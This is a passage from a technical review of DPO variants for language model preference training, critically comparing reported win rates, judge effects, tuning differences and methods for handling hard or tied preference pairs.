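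The pairs below the 0.5 threshold may nearly all be exact ties. Every rating in the printed examples is a multiple of 0.5, and Pang and colleagues describe 0.5 as the minimum gap. When two answers tie, marking one as chosen is arbitrary, so DPO would learn an arbitrary preference, while supervised training would imitate an answer rated as highly as the other. The supervised stage also doesn't use the preference, so the result is weak evidence that close preferences contain useful information.

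The whole gain disappeared when Pang and colleagues swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next-hardest tenth, so that DPO trained on the hardest pairs and the supervised stage used the next-hardest. The length-controlled win rate fell from 14.42% to 8.72%, below ordinary DPO. They nonetheless present this as robustness to errors in the ratings, because the score is still comparable with the baselines.

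DPO on ties alone does not seem damaging enough to explain the fall from 14.42% to 8.72%. When Pang and colleagues used DPO on 2,000 pairs with equal ratings, Llama 3's length-controlled win rate dropped from 3.73% to 2.68% when both answers were rated highly and to 2.88% when both were rated poorly. Mistral's rose from 2.39% to 4.20% and 3.27%, respectively. Repeated runs would show how much of the fall from 14.42% to 8.72% is due to chance.

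### Why the rerun of Selective DPO disagrees

Gao and colleagues reported that Selective DPO beat ordinary DPO by 6.7 points in length-controlled win rate on Llama 3. In the rerun, it lost to DPO by 0.5 points on that measure, although its raw win rate was almost twice DPO's. It beat DPO on length-controlled win rate with a Qwen2.5 model (3.12% against 2.38%) and on Argilla's mixture (3.59% against 2.90%).

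The judge is one likely reason for the disagreement. Gao and colleagues took their DPO score of 18.2% from the SimPO paper. Pang and colleagues tested the DPO model released with that paper, using GPT-4.1 as the judge instead of GPT-4 Turbo, and it scored 9.37%. Differences in how the two groups generated the answers could also have contributed. The gap between the two baseline scores is larger than most of the gains these papers report.

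In the rerun, Selective DPO's raw win rate was more than three times its length-controlled one, possibly because of answer length. The two rates were nearly equal in Gao and colleagues' tests, at 25.3% and 24.9%. The rerun may have produced longer answers, or GPT-4.1 may have favoured long answers more.

The high raw win rates may also be wrong. The standard error of a win rate $p$ over 805 questions is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/805}$, and this formula matches the published standard errors for every other Llama 3 run in Pang and colleagues' table. For MixDPO the formula gives 1.70 points, but the table lists 0.92, which would correspond to a raw win rate near 7% or 93%. For Selective DPO it gives 1.62 points, but the table lists 1.76, which would correspond to a raw win rate near 50%. Either the standard errors or the win rates for these two methods are probably misprinted or from other runs.

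MixDPO and most of its baselines were also tuned differently. Pang and colleagues tried several learning rates for MixDPO on UltraFeedback, while most of the baselines were published models that other researchers had tuned with another judge. In their comparison of difficulty measures, MixDPO did much better with rating gaps than with reward-model gaps (14.42% against 7.05%), but the reward-model run used a learning rate ten times lower.

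Selective DPO's result on Llama 3 Instruct looks like a failed run. It scored 3.25%, compared with 19.53% for DPO and 29.47% for MixDPO. The same model scored 24.06% before any preference training in another group's test with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, so the rerun must have badly damaged it. Performance did not collapse like this in the earlier rerun by Huang and colleagues, which also used a Llama 3 model.

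### Do remedies for displacement help?

If displacement caused the harm from hard pairs, methods that prevent it should improve on DPO. Pang and colleagues tested several on UltraFeedback with Llama 3, and all scored below ordinary DPO's 9.37%. Adding a supervised term to every pair gave 4.25%. DPOP, a loss that penalizes any fall in the chosen answer's probability, gave 4.53%. Dropping the most problematic 10% of pairs, as measured by CHES, gave 8.13%, and dropping half gave 6.16%. Poor tuning could explain these results, but they also fit the view that displacement is mostly harmless in general instruction-following.

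Changing the loss can reduce displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposes a loss called SquaredPO and tracks chosen answers whose probability fell in the first pass over the data. In one experiment, the probability kept falling in the second pass for 99.99% of these answers under DPO, compared with 10.91% under SquaredPO. But reducing displacement doesn't guarantee a better model. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a supervised term largely stopped the chosen answers from becoming less probable, yet the model still lost ability on tasks outside the training target.

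### Testing small changes to the model

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ComPO*, also keep hard pairs but use the rejected answers as well. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who measured ranking accuracy.) They count a pair as hard if the reference model's log-probabilities for the two answers differ by at most 3. After DPO on the other pairs, their method tests 1,600 or more small random changes to the model's output layer. A change passes if it makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, so a change that lowers both probabilities fails even if it widens the gap between them. The method then moves the weights towards the changes that passed and away from those that failed.

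*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), the extended version of the work, reports these length-controlled win rates with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. "Base" models have had only supervised training on example conversations.

| Run | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 9.71 | 24.14 | 4.14 | 32.59 |
| DPO without hard pairs | 9.41 | 23.89 | 4.28 | 32.92 |
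| DPO without hard pairs, then ComPO on 100 of them | 11.66 | 26.17 | 5.39 | 35.79 |

Dropping the hard pairs made almost no difference, so pairs that are hard by this measure seem neither useful nor harmful under DPO. ComPO then added 1.1 to 2.9 points. However, the figure for Mistral Instruct is the best of five runs. Using their average of 25.02% reduces the gain over DPO without hard pairs from 2.3 points to 1.1. The ablations don't include ComPO on 100 easy pairs, so the benefit could come from ComPO itself rather than from the hard pairs.

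Mistral Instruct did worse on Arena-Hard with ComPO than with DPO, scoring 10.5 instead of 14.4, much as Llama 3 did worse with MixDPO. Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest that the judge penalized Mistral Instruct's shorter answers, which averaged 468 in length, down from 513. But with GPT-4.1 as the judge, ComPO averaged 10.8 and DPO scored 10.4, so the direction of the effect depended on the judge. They also caution that a higher length-controlled win rate doesn't prove that answers became shorter, although Pang and colleagues interpret their own higher rate that way.

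### Giving pairs different weights

Other methods keep the DPO loss but change how much each pair counts. *Margin Adaptive DPO* gives more weight to pairs with a small reward-model gap and less to pairs with a large one, to keep the model from becoming overconfident on easy pairs. This is nearly the opposite of MixDPO, which removes the preference loss from the closest pairs. When two responses are exactly tied, the label is random and extra weight only makes the model learn it faster, so the method depends on close pairs having reliable labels.

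*DA-DPO* (2026), a method for models that take images as well as text, multiplies each pair's margin by a factor $\hat\beta$ based on its difficulty. The aim is again to reduce overfitting on easy pairs. The strength of a pair's pull on the model becomes proportional to

$$\hat\beta\,\sigma(-\hat\beta m)$$

where $m$ is the ordinary implicit margin. At a margin of 0, a pair with $\hat\beta=2$ has a pull of 1 and one with $\hat\beta=0.5$ a pull of 0.25. At a margin of 2, the order reverses, with pulls of 0.04 and 0.13. A larger factor therefore makes a pair count more early in training and less later, so this kind of weighting changes the timing of what the model learns even when the pairs arrive in random order.
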